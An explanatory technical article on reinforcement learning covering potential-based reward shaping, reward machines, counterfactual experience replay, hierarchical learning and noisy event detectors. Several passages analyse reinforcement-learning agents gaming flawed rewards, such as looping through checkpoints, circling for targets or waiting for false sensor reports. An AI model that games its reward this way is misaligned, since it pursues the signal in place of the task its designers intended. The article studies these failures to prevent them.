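The agent gets 0.9 when it first enters A, so it has a reward to learn from on its first step. If it loops forever, the small losses that follow add up to exactly 0.9 and cancel that reward. The shaping rewards of the intended run also add up to zero. Shaping therefore leaves both returns unchanged, at 0 for looping and 0.531 for finishing.

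On the last step of the intended run, the agent earns 1 for finishing but loses the potential of 2 it had built up at A and B. Staying away from C doesn't avoid that loss, because the agent then loses 0.2 on every step, which also adds up to 2 after discounting.

### Why the formula contains the discount factor

A simpler rule would give a reward of 1 for picking up a box and a penalty of 1 for dropping it. If the agent drops the box one step after picking it up, the penalty is discounted to 0.9, so the agent gains 0.1. If it drops the box ten steps after picking it up, the penalty is discounted to 0.35 and the agent gains 0.65.

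Raising γ greatly reduces the net reward from each lap but only slightly reduces the total, because later laps then count for more. An agent that picks up and drops the box forever earns 1 − γ + γ² − …, or 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99. That is less than the 1 it would earn by picking up the box and keeping it. Both behaviors earn reward for handling a box, even if the task doesn't need one.

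With shaping, the designer gives the state a potential of 1 while the agent holds the box and 0 otherwise. Picking up the box earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Dropping it earns 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the total is zero. Waiting before the drop doesn't help, because each step spent holding the box earns −0.1. Picking it up, holding it for one step and then dropping it gives 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0.

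Without discounting, the difference in potential between states is enough to make the added rewards cancel around a loop. Klassen repairs the bicycle example by having the potential rise by 3 from each state to the next, so a step forward and a step back total −2, as they did before the designer added intermediate rewards.

### Why every policy shifts by the same amount

The cancellation doesn't depend on the corridor. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

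[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of γ, so these terms cancel, leaving γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one place to another depends on the two places and not on the route.

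If the run never ends, the term with s_T shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same constant.

The same result follows from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action under the best policy by what comes next:

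Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ·max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Klassen's slides go through the proof. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Let Q̂(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The line above is then the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q̂ as the action values. For γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values of the shaped task. In each state s, they differ from the original values by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so the best action does not change.

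In the corridor, right after the agent first enters A, going right has a value of 0.590 and going left has a value of 0.478. Shaping changes these values to −0.410 and −0.522, but the gap is still 0.112.

Klassen adds that this shift holds for any policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls slightly short of the best in the shaped task therefore falls short by the same amount in the original, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state where the potential is zero and no more rewards arrive.

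*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the proof to several agents, each of which can have its own potential. Shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

### Is any other form safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an added reward F can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is best in the shaped task is also best in the original one.

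An intermediate reward F that no potential can produce can still be harmless in the designer's environment. The theorem shows only that, for given states, actions and γ, such an F does harm in some environment. For example, the next-due rule gives 1 for A and 1 for B on top of the reward at C, and no potential can produce those rewards at γ = 0.9. The rule is still harmless in the corridor, because walking straight to C remains the best policy.

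Rewarding an intermediate step can make the agent learn a worse route even if it never gets that reward twice. Suppose an office has two coffee machines. The first is one step from the agent and nine more from the office door, and the second is four steps away and two more from the door. If the only reward is 1 for delivering the coffee, the second route is better, with a return of 0.590 against 0.387 at γ = 0.9. If picking up the coffee also earns 1, the first route has a return of 1.387 and the second 1.319, so the agent learns to take ten steps instead of six. With a potential of 1 for carrying coffee, each route keeps its original return.

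The original theorem assumes that any state might follow any other, but designers usually know something about the environment, for instance that an agent in a grid can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues weaken the assumption by starting from a list of the transitions that might be possible. They require only that whenever two different states could follow a state s, the agent might have a separate action for reaching each one. Under that condition, bounded potentials still give the only added reward that preserves the best policies for every original reward and every environment consistent with the list. This covers a grid whose walls the designer doesn't know. They leave open whether even weaker assumptions would do.

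Their work also gives a check that takes less computation than adding up the reward around every closed path. The check compares a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end. A potential-based reward must give the same discounted total on both, so a mismatch proves that the reward is not potential-based. The corridor's original reward fails this check, because going from cell 2 into A and back earns 1, while going from cell 2 to cell 3 and back earns 0. Finding no mismatch proves that a reward is potential-based only if any two steps out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later. The corridor does not meet this requirement at cell 6, because entering C ends the episode.

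### Flags in a fixed order

Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a task much like the corridor. An agent in a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. They enlarged the state to record which flags the agent had collected, which also let the potential depend on the agent's progress.

They built the task on a simpler one, in which the agent only had to cross the grid from one corner to the other. Each step gave a reward of −1, there was no discounting, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. For the simpler task, they estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 and used the negative of that estimate as the potential, so a state 8 cells from the goal had a potential of −10. They also tried half that potential.

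For the flags, they used

Φ₀(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 presumably reflects that an agent between two flags is, on average, halfway to the next. The potential starts at −0.9t, rises by 0.2t with each flag and reaches −0.1t after the fourth. If t is 20, each flag earns 4 when the agent collects it and reaching the goal earns 2, on top of the cost of 1 per step. Every run that reaches the goal gets 18 in total from shaping, so the agent still does best by getting there quickly.

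These potentials imitate the value of a state for a reason Klassen points out. If the potential of every state equalled the best return from it, the best return in the shaped task would be zero everywhere. The agent could then find the right action by looking one step ahead.

The learning curves for the flags show three agents: one without shaping, one with Φ₀ and one with Φ₁, a more finely tuned estimate of the remaining steps. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can cut learning time substantially. But the test suits shaping well, because anyone who can see the grid can estimate how many steps remain. In a larger task, making that estimate may be the hard part.

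### Potentials from a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically from a reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any event happen, and calculate the best return v from each machine state. The potential of that state is −v.

In the coffee task at γ = 0.9, the state u₁ (has coffee) has v = 1, because one event completes the delivery. The state u₀ (no coffee yet) has v = 0.9, because the delivery is two events away. The potentials are therefore −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for both endings. The shaping formula gives:

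- 0.09 for each step the agent spends waiting in u₀
- 0 for getting the coffee
- 0.1 for each step it spends waiting in u₁
- 1 for delivering the coffee, on top of the original 1
- 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee, and 1 for breaking one afterwards

At first sight this seems to bring back the fault that shaping should prevent. The agent earns reward for standing still, and it earns ten times as much for breaking a decoration. Adding up whole runs shows that neither is an exploit:

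| What the agent does | Original return | Shaped return | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the start forever | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gets the coffee, then waits forever | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delivers the coffee in two moves | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Every run gains exactly 0.9, the negative of the starting potential. An agent that delivers the coffee also gets this 0.9, so it loses nothing by not waiting.

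The waiting loop earns a positive reward on every lap because the potential is negative. A loop of n steps that starts and ends in s has a discounted total of (γⁿ − 1)·Φ(s), which is positive when Φ(s) is below zero. The check that worked for counters, looking for closed paths with a positive total, would therefore flag this reward even though it is harmless. With discounting, the correct check compares the returns of whole runs.

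Toro Icarte and colleagues chose the negative sign to encourage the agent to move towards finishing the task. With +v as the potential, waiting in u₀ would give a reward of −0.09 per step, the two-move delivery would have a shaped return of 0, and the other three runs would have −0.9. The delivery's return is 0.9 higher than the others under either sign, so the choice affects only how the agent learns.

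### Where an episode ends

The guarantee holds only if all terminal states have the same potential, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, so the broken decoration can't have a worse potential than the delivered coffee. Suppose the designer gives the failure state a potential of −5 anyway. Breaking a decoration at the start then gives a reward of 0.9 × (−5) + 0.9 = −3.6, which amounts to a new penalty. The designer may want one, but a penalty meant to change behaviour belongs in the task's own reward.

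*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that unequal potentials at final states can mislead an agent. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

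The error comes from the term γ^T·Φ(s_T), which depends on where the run ends. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he now points out that this fails because the same imbalance can occur one state earlier. He instead sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops.

The potential must also drop to zero when a time limit cuts off a run. Suppose the corridor has no discounting, k as the potential and a limit of 100 steps. If the designer resets the potential only at C, an agent that visits A and B and then stays away from C keeps a shaping reward of 2. An agent that finishes gives the 2 back and gets 1 in total, so stalling is the better choice. If the potential also drops to zero at the time limit, stalling earns 0. A state needs zero potential only in episodes that end there, and can keep its usual potential in the others.

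### A faulty reward stays faulty

Shaping preserves the best policy of the original task, even when that policy is a loop. If each visit to a checkpoint earns 1, the loop on A has a return of 5.26 and the intended run has a return of 2.26. Adding potentials changes both returns by the same amount, so the loop's return is still 3 higher. The CoastRunners boat would keep circling for its targets, and the two equally good ways around the small boat race would remain equally good.

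A designer therefore has to remove the checkpoint rewards before adding a potential. The original reward should cover only what the designer wants for its own sake, such as reaching C after A and B, and the potential can then provide hints about how to get there.

### Shaping as a first guess

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how shaping affects learning by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaping rewards. The other gets no shaping, but its estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s).

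Suppose both agents take the same first step and earn r. Both estimates are then off by r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potentials come from the shaping reward for the first agent and from the starting estimates for the second. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and by induction they keep doing so. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s, so the agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates. Nearly all the usual methods do this, including those that add random moves for exploration.

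For a Q-learning agent with a table of estimates, the potential acts as an initial guess at the values, which training then overwrites. Toro Icarte and colleagues started their estimates at 2 in the grid experiments. With the automatic potentials, their coffee agent learned like an unshaped agent whose estimates started at 1.1 without the coffee and 1.0 with it. The true values are at most 0.9 and 1, so shaping replaced a large overestimate with a close estimate.

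A poor potential acts as a poor initial estimate of the values, and Wiewiora warns that it can slow learning, for instance when it puts the estimates below their true values. For agents that store values in a table, he recommends setting the initial values directly and leaving out the shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and there is no such table.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines what makes an initial estimate useful. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)·Q₀. An agent that favours high estimates then repeats actions whose estimates rose and avoids those whose estimates fell, so shaping speeds up learning when estimates rise for steps in the right direction and fall for the others.

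The corridor potential fails this test at the final step, where it matters most. If estimates start at zero, the agent earns 1 − 2 = −1 the first time it enters C, so its estimate for finishing falls. Finishing is still the best policy, but the agent needs more experience to learn that. Dividing the potential by 3 leaves a reward of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 for the final step, so the estimate rises. Müller and Kudenko show more generally that when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and estimates start at zero, every potential should lie between 0 and 1.

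Even a perfect potential can fail with the wrong starting estimates. On a 25×25 grid, they used the best return from each state as the potential, so that every right move earned zero and every wrong one earned less. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a long time to settle, and starting at 0.01 was steadier. (Their own argument favours a start slightly below zero, so the sign may be a misprint.)

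Starting estimates are hard to choose in a deep network, so the designer shifts the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward on every ordinary step by b. To cancel a step cost of 1 when estimates start at zero, the designer sets b = 1. With γ = 0.95, this lowers the potentials by 20. The best policy stays the same because terminal states keep a potential of zero.

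The drawback of this shift is that any step that ends the episode now earns an extra 20, even if the episode ends only because it reached the time limit. In a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, only the matching offset led to the best policy within the training budget, and only in some runs. In the other runs, the agent kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. When the grid gave a reward only at the goal, the matching offset was the only one that worked for all three starting values tested.

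They then tried two standard control problems with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of -1. They used the car's speed as the potential, which is an imperfect hint because the car has to slow down whenever it turns around. Of the offsets they tried, only 0 and 1 let the network solve the task reliably, and 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1 for keeping a pole upright, offsets of zero or below sped up learning and positive ones ruined it.

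A positive potential can also penalize small steps forward. The agent loses reward when an improvement is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times its current potential. At γ = 0.9, for example, moving from a potential of 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.90 = −0.045. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially, so that the smallest rewarded improvement no longer depends on how far the agent has already come. With their growth factor of 32 over the whole range and γ = 0.95, that improvement is about 1.5 percent of the range when the offset matches the step reward and the starting estimates.

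## Does an agent learn faster when it can read the reward machine?

A reward that enforces the right order can still be too rare for an agent to learn from quickly. In the coffee task, the agent earns nothing until it has picked up the coffee and reached the office, so an untrained agent may wander for a long time before its first reward. Shaping adds hints to the reward, but a reward machine also makes it possible to show the learner how the reward is computed. Learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box, as if it came from the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody has to program it, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner. An algorithm that can look up the machine's transitions can work out what a move would have earned at any other stage of the task, without trying it there.

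They compare two ways of using this knowledge with ordinary learning. Both were faster than ordinary learning in all their experiments, but each does badly on some tasks.

### Ordinary learning over pairs

The simplest method is to train a standard algorithm such as Q-learning on pairs of environment state and machine state. This can find the best policy, but it doesn't use the machine's structure and updates only one estimate after each move.

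The agent therefore relearns much the same thing in each machine state. If it walks into the office without coffee, it learns nothing about entering with coffee, so it must find the office again once it has the coffee.

### Replaying each move in every machine state

Counterfactual experiences fix this by reusing each real move. After the agent moves from s to s′, the algorithm does three things:

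1. It asks the labelling function which events occurred.
2. For every machine state, it looks up the reward and the next machine state that the machine would have given for those events.
3. It learns from all of these experiences, the real one and the copies.

When the agent enters the office without coffee, the real experience earns 0 and leaves the machine in u₀. The copy starts in u₁ (has coffee), so it earns 1 and ends the episode. If each update replaces the old estimate, the estimate for entering the office with coffee goes from 0 to 1. The next time the agent steps into the cell from which it entered the office, the estimate for taking that step with coffee goes to 0.9. By the time the agent first finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

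The key-and-door corridor shows how much sooner useful rewards can arrive. Suppose the agent earns 1 only for reaching the door with the key. If it moves at random, this takes 28 steps on average. The "has key" copy earns 1 when the agent first reaches the door, with or without the key, which takes only 12 steps on average.

The copies are accurate because the environment doesn't depend on the machine state. A step to the right leads to the same cells with the same probabilities whatever state the machine is in. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that Q-learning with copies still converges to the best policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof covers estimates stored in a table, not neural networks.

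The method also needs an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from behaviour other than its current policy. Q-learning, DQN and DDPG all qualify. DQN stores its value estimates in a neural network, and DDPG handles continuous actions such as the force on a joint. An earlier version of the method from 2018, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. The two versions behave identically when the estimates are stored in tables.

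### One sub-policy for each transition

Hierarchical learning breaks the task into smaller ones. For every transition between two machine states, the agent learns a sub-policy trained only to cause that transition. A high-level policy chooses which sub-policy to run next.

For example, an agent might have to bring both coffee and mail to the office, in either order. The machine has five transitions that change its state: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and delivery. At the start, the high-level policy chooses between coffee and mail, and it can learn to pick whichever is closer. The chosen sub-policy then controls the agent until the machine changes state or the episode ends. The sub-policy receives the machine's reward plus a bonus for causing the right transition. Every real move also updates all the other sub-policies, using copies as before.

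The bonus gives the agent something to learn from at each stage, but it also makes each sub-policy short-sighted. In the office with two coffee machines, using the nearer one makes the whole delivery longer. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, the sub-policy for getting coffee earns 1 by going to the nearer machine, one step away, and 0.729 by going to the farther one, four steps away, so it goes to the nearer one. The high-level policy can't correct this, because it can choose "get coffee" but not which machine to use.

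Learning with copies avoids this mistake because its estimate for heading towards a coffee machine includes the discounted value of everything that follows. That estimate is higher for the farther machine because going there makes the whole delivery shorter.

A designer could fix the hierarchy by giving the reward machine a separate state for coffee from each coffee machine. The high-level policy could then choose between two sub-policies, but the designer would have to know in advance that the choice matters.

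### Results in the grids and the water world

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the three methods in three discrete or continuous worlds, and then on a simulated robot.

| Domain | Tasks | Runs | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4 | 60 | Q-learning with a table |
| Minecraft-like grid | 10 | 6 on each of 10 maps | Q-learning with a table |
| Water world | 10 | 2 on each of 10 maps | Double DQN |
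| Half-cheetah robot | 2, learned separately | 20 | DDPG |

The office tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, always without breaking a decoration. The agent switched to the next task after every episode. Learning with copies quickly reached the best possible performance on all four tasks and far outperformed ordinary learning over pairs. Hierarchical learning was faster at first but settled on worse routes. When the agent had to learn only the hardest task, delivering both items, learning with copies still performed best, but by a smaller margin. The smaller margin makes sense, because with four tasks the agent also learns about the other three from each move.

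The size of the shortfall depends on the metric. The researchers scored agents by average reward per step, so a policy that takes 104 steps where 100 would do scores 0.96. Under discounted return at γ = 0.9, which they used in 2018, the same policy would score 0.66.

In the Minecraft-like grid, the tasks ranged from making a plank, which takes two steps, to getting a gem, which takes five. Ordinary learning made almost no progress, so the gap was much larger than in the office. The ranking of copies and hierarchical learning stayed the same.

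The water world has continuous positions and speeds, so the agents used neural networks. Learning from copies again led to the best policies, both when one network learned all ten tasks and when it learned only a strict sequence of three colours. QRM did about as well with a network of 64 units per layer for each machine state, while the single network that learned from copies needed 1,024 units per layer.

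### Two tasks for a running robot

The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with two legs and six joints, had 1,000 steps in the first task to run as many laps as it could between two points. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps with copies and about six with hierarchical learning. Ordinary learning over pairs was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

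The difference of three laps comes from the turns. A sub-policy that only has to reach the next point runs at full speed until it gets there, then overshoots. The agent that learned from copies slowed down before each point so it could turn quickly.

Copies help with laps because the robot often reaches one point when the machine requires the other. The real move earns nothing, but one of its copies completes a lap. But in the second task, the robot had to reach a distant point F, passing B, C, D and E on the way, and earned 1,000 only at F. No copy can earn that reward until the robot has run all the way to F, and by then the real experience earns it too. The three-checkpoint corridor has the same problem if the agent earns a reward only at C, since copies don't get a randomly moving agent there any sooner.

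Hierarchical learning did best on this task, reaching F in under 90 steps. Its sub-policies earned a bonus at each of the five points, and running at full speed to the next point is also close to the best way of reaching F. With copies, the robot reached F in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably. The researchers designed this task to suit hierarchical learning, so it shows what can go wrong with copies but not how often it does.

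### Shaping helped only in the grids

Toro Icarte and colleagues also combined each method with shaping, using potentials computed from the machine. In the office and the Minecraft-like grid, shaping helped ordinary learning and learning with copies, but not hierarchical learning. In the water world, when one network learned all ten tasks, shaping made every method worse.

They don't know why it hurt hierarchical learning, and they don't explain the water world result. The starting estimates may be one cause. As in the coffee task, their potentials reward waiting and failing, though this doesn't change the best policy. In the grids, the estimates started so high that these small rewards still lowered them. A neural network's estimates usually start near zero, so a positive reward for touching the wrong ball would raise the estimate for doing so, and the network would have to unlearn it.

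### The extra computation

Copying each experience for every machine state takes more computing time, because the algorithm makes one update per state instead of one per move. Hierarchical learning makes one update per machine transition. When an agent learns several tasks together, both methods generate experiences for every state of every task's machine.

| Domain | Ordinary learning | Copies | Hierarchical learning |
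|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
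| Half-cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Half-cheetah, distant point | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

Using copies slowed training most on the ten-task grid, where it took 38 times as long as ordinary learning. On the robot, copies added almost no time. The updates can run in parallel, so a stronger graphics processor narrows the gap. The extra computing time is worthwhile when moves in the environment are slow or expensive, or when ordinary learning never finds a reward.

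### How much a large machine slows learning

The convergence proof guarantees that an agent using copies eventually finds the best policy, but it doesn't show how quickly. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, give a rate for a related algorithm. They measure regret, the return an agent loses during training compared with always following the best policy.

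Their machines are probabilistic, so the same event can lead to different machine states. In their example, a warehouse robot arrives to collect an item, and 20 percent of the time the item isn't ready. The robot knows the machine and its probabilities but has to learn what its own moves do.

Let H be the number of steps in an episode, O the number of environment states, A the number of actions, Q the number of machine states and T the total number of steps. Once T is large enough, the regret of the algorithm that reads the reward machine grows roughly as √(HOAT). The regret of ordinary learning over pairs of environment and machine states grows at least as fast as √(QHOAT). A task with ten unordered steps has 1,024 machine states, so ordinary learning could lose about 32 times as much reward.

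The saving, like the copies, is possible because only the environment is unknown. The algorithm therefore counts how often the agent has tried each action in each cell, whatever the machine state, and encourages it to try the actions with low counts.

For the simple formula, "large enough" means that T is at least H³O³A². That is about 1.3 billion steps in their largest warehouse, which has 25 cells, five actions and episodes of 15 steps. Below that threshold, other terms in the bound can dominate, though they also don't grow with the number of machine states, except through a logarithm.

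The algorithm did well even in experiments much smaller than the theory requires. It beat ordinary learning over pairs in warehouses of 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 cells, with a wider margin in the larger ones. In another test, with a swimmer in a row of 5, 10 or 15 positions, it clearly beat two earlier algorithms for deterministic machines in the two longer rows, but not obviously in the shortest.

### Copying more than the machine state

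The same method works for other kinds of memory. *About Time* (2025) studies timed reward machines, which have clocks and can require the agent to act within certain time windows. After each move, its algorithm simulates other clock readings and delays instead of other machine states. On Taxi and Frozen Lake, two small grid worlds, this led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes.

Varricchione and colleagues report a sharper contrast for a machine with counters in a grid called LetterEnv, where the agent learned the task with copies but failed with plain Q-learning. They suggest that copies might also help the agents that have to observe a whole stack, but they did not test this.

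Copies still don't help an agent find a goal that it never reaches. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding hindsight experience replay, in which the agent learns from a failed attempt as if the place where it ended had been the goal. The method copies each attempt for every machine state, then applies hindsight to all the copies. Toro Icarte and colleagues had suggested exploring this combination.

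They tested four versions of DDPG on simulated car parking and a robot arm, with 20 runs per method in the parking tasks. Copies alone coped well when the machine was large, but gave little benefit when the goal was hard to find. Hindsight alone showed roughly the opposite pattern. The combination was best or close to it on every task, and they report that on one of the hardest parking tasks it was the only version to learn a successful policy. (Elsewhere they credit hindsight alone with doing well on the same task, so its exact margin there is unclear.)

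### Sub-policies that look past their own stage

Miao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *T4NMTD*, try to keep the speed of hierarchical learning without its short-sightedness. They build sub-tasks by grouping transitions that share an event. In the coffee-and-mail task, getting coffee before or after the mail would belong to the same sub-task, so the agent learns the skill once. There are at most twice as many sub-tasks as events, while the number of transitions can be far larger.

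Each sub-task has its own learner, which trains in parallel in its own copy of the environment. When a learner completes a transition, it adds the estimated value of the next sub-task. The coffee learner would therefore take into account the long walk from the nearer machine. Removing this added value made performance worse on every task tested.

They compared the method with six others on eight simulated tasks, two each in a water world, a half-cheetah, a racing car and a frozen lake, with ten repeats. Their method succeeded every time on all eight tasks, after 0.8 to 4.9 million steps in the environment. QRM succeeded every time on one water world task, 16 percent of the time on one racing task and never on the other six. Hierarchical learning for reward machines succeeded 40 percent of the time on that racing task, 10 percent on one frozen lake task and never on the rest.

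The older methods did badly in this comparison, but it may have put them at a disadvantage. Miao and colleagues added their own reward shaping to every method to make the test fair, although Toro Icarte and colleagues had found that shaping hurt all their methods in the multitask water world. The runs that never succeeded also stopped after 2 to 20 million steps, so a zero means the method had not succeeded by then.

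Miao and colleagues blame the copies, which they say contain inaccurate experiences and rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the convergence proof, because if the detected events are correct, a copy contains exactly what the machine would have given. A more likely problem is that many copies describe situations that can't happen. In the corridor, for example, an agent in cell 5 has always passed A and B, so two of the three experiences from that cell are useless. They do no harm in a table, but a neural network has to fit them too, and larger machines may produce many more.

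Their method also restarts each learner from saved situations partway through the task. A simulator can do this easily, but a physical robot can't.

### Larger worlds

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of environments. A language model writes the reward machine, the code for the labelling function and a short description of each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current state's description instead of an arbitrary state number, so similar sub-goals have similar encodings.

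Their agent solved three long grid-world puzzles with keys, doors and blocked paths, on which the other methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like 3D world that changes in every episode, it learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it in most cases succeeded more often than an agent with a sparse reward.

They used only three random seeds per experiment and didn't compare their agent with copies or hierarchical learning. Most of the other agents had a sparse reward, while theirs earned rewards for sub-goals. The gains could therefore come mainly from the extra rewards, which a simple counter could also have provided.

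One of their tests does separate the two. They trained a single agent on up to ten grid tasks at once, removing either the descriptions or the rewards for sub-goals. Without the rewards, performance fell quickly as they added tasks. The agent that had rewards but no descriptions learned something but struggled, because it couldn't tell which sub-goal was active. Only the agent with both still performed well on all ten tasks. In another test, an agent trained on two tasks solved a new one made of familiar sub-goals without further training, which Toro Icarte and colleagues had listed as an open problem for reward machines.

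All these experiments, including those with robot arms, ran in simulation. Lin and Zhang cite successful uses of reward machines in robot manipulation and locomotion but don't compare learning methods there. The direct evidence that copies or hierarchical learning beat ordinary learning over pairs comes from grids, moving balls and simple simulated machines. The experiments with the 3D world and robot arms show only that a reward machine beats a sparse reward.

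## What happens when the events that drive the record are detected wrongly?

A reward machine changes state whenever the labelling function outputs an event, whether or not the event happened. Suppose the corridor agent is rewarded under the next-due rule and has visited A. If the detector wrongly detects B while the agent is in cell 2, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a checkpoint it hasn't reached, and C becomes due. This does little harm in the corridor, because the agent has to pass B on its way to C. In an open room, it would go straight to C and skip B.

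A missed event lowers the return more the earlier it comes. If the detector misses A, A is still due when the agent enters B and C, so the run earns nothing instead of 2.26 at γ = 0.9. Missing B lowers the return by 1.26, and missing C lowers it by 0.53. An agent that can see the record can notice that A is still due, step off and step back on, which lowers its return only to 1.83. This helps only if the second visit has a fresh chance of being detected. If a camera can't see cell 1, revisiting it won't help.

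### When waiting for a false report pays

If the detector wrongly reports the next checkpoint on 5 percent of steps, an agent that keeps pushing against the wall in cell 0 gets a false report every 20 steps on average, so it collects all three rewards in about 60 steps without visiting any checkpoint.

| Discounting | Return from waiting in cell 0 | Return from walking to C |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.49 | 2.26 |
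| γ = 0.99 | 2.12 | 2.91 |
| None, 100-step limit | 2.84 | 3 |

The returns for walking leave out false reports, which could only raise them or leave them the same. In this corridor, waiting can't beat walking as long as false reports are equally likely everywhere and moving carries no penalty, because the walking agent gets the same false reports plus the true ones.

A small penalty for moving changes that. Suppose each move is penalized by 0.03, standing still has no penalty, and there is no discounting. Over 100 steps, walking to C earns about 2.80, waiting earns 2.84, and stepping into A and then standing still earns 2.93. The agent therefore has a reason to do the first part of the task, which takes the fewest moves, and then stop.

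Waiting can also win if the false reports come only in one place, perhaps because a poster there looks like the checkpoint. Let V be the value of waiting by the poster for one reward, and p the chance of a false report on each step. With probability p the agent earns 1 now, and otherwise it is in the same position one step later, so V = p + (1 − p)·γ·V, which gives

V = p / (1 − (1 − p)·γ).

Walking d steps to the real checkpoint is worth γ^(d − 1). With p = 0.05, the two compare as follows:

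| γ | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the checkpoint is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 12 steps away |
| 0.99 | 0.840 | 19 steps away |
| 0.999 | 0.981 | 20 steps away |

A detector that the agent can trigger at will is worse than either. If some gesture in cell 0 made the detector report whichever checkpoint was due, the agent would earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 in three steps, more than it earns by walking. The agent that put a bucket on its head instead of watering tomatoes exploited the same kind of weakness. A counter that never falls still limits the damage, because it can give only three rewards however bad the detector is. Under the lap rule, the agent could keep repeating the gesture and collecting the rewards for A, B and C until the episode ended.

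### A 99 percent accurate sensor that is often wrong

Even a very good sensor's reports are unreliable when the event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) work through the coffee task in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, using a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Their sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both when the agent is at a coffee machine and when it isn't. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the sensor fires correctly on 0.99 × 2/108 = 1.83 percent of readings and wrongly on 0.01 × 106/108 = 0.98 percent. So when it fires, the agent is at a coffee machine only 65 percent of the time. For the single office cell, the same calculation gives 48 percent.

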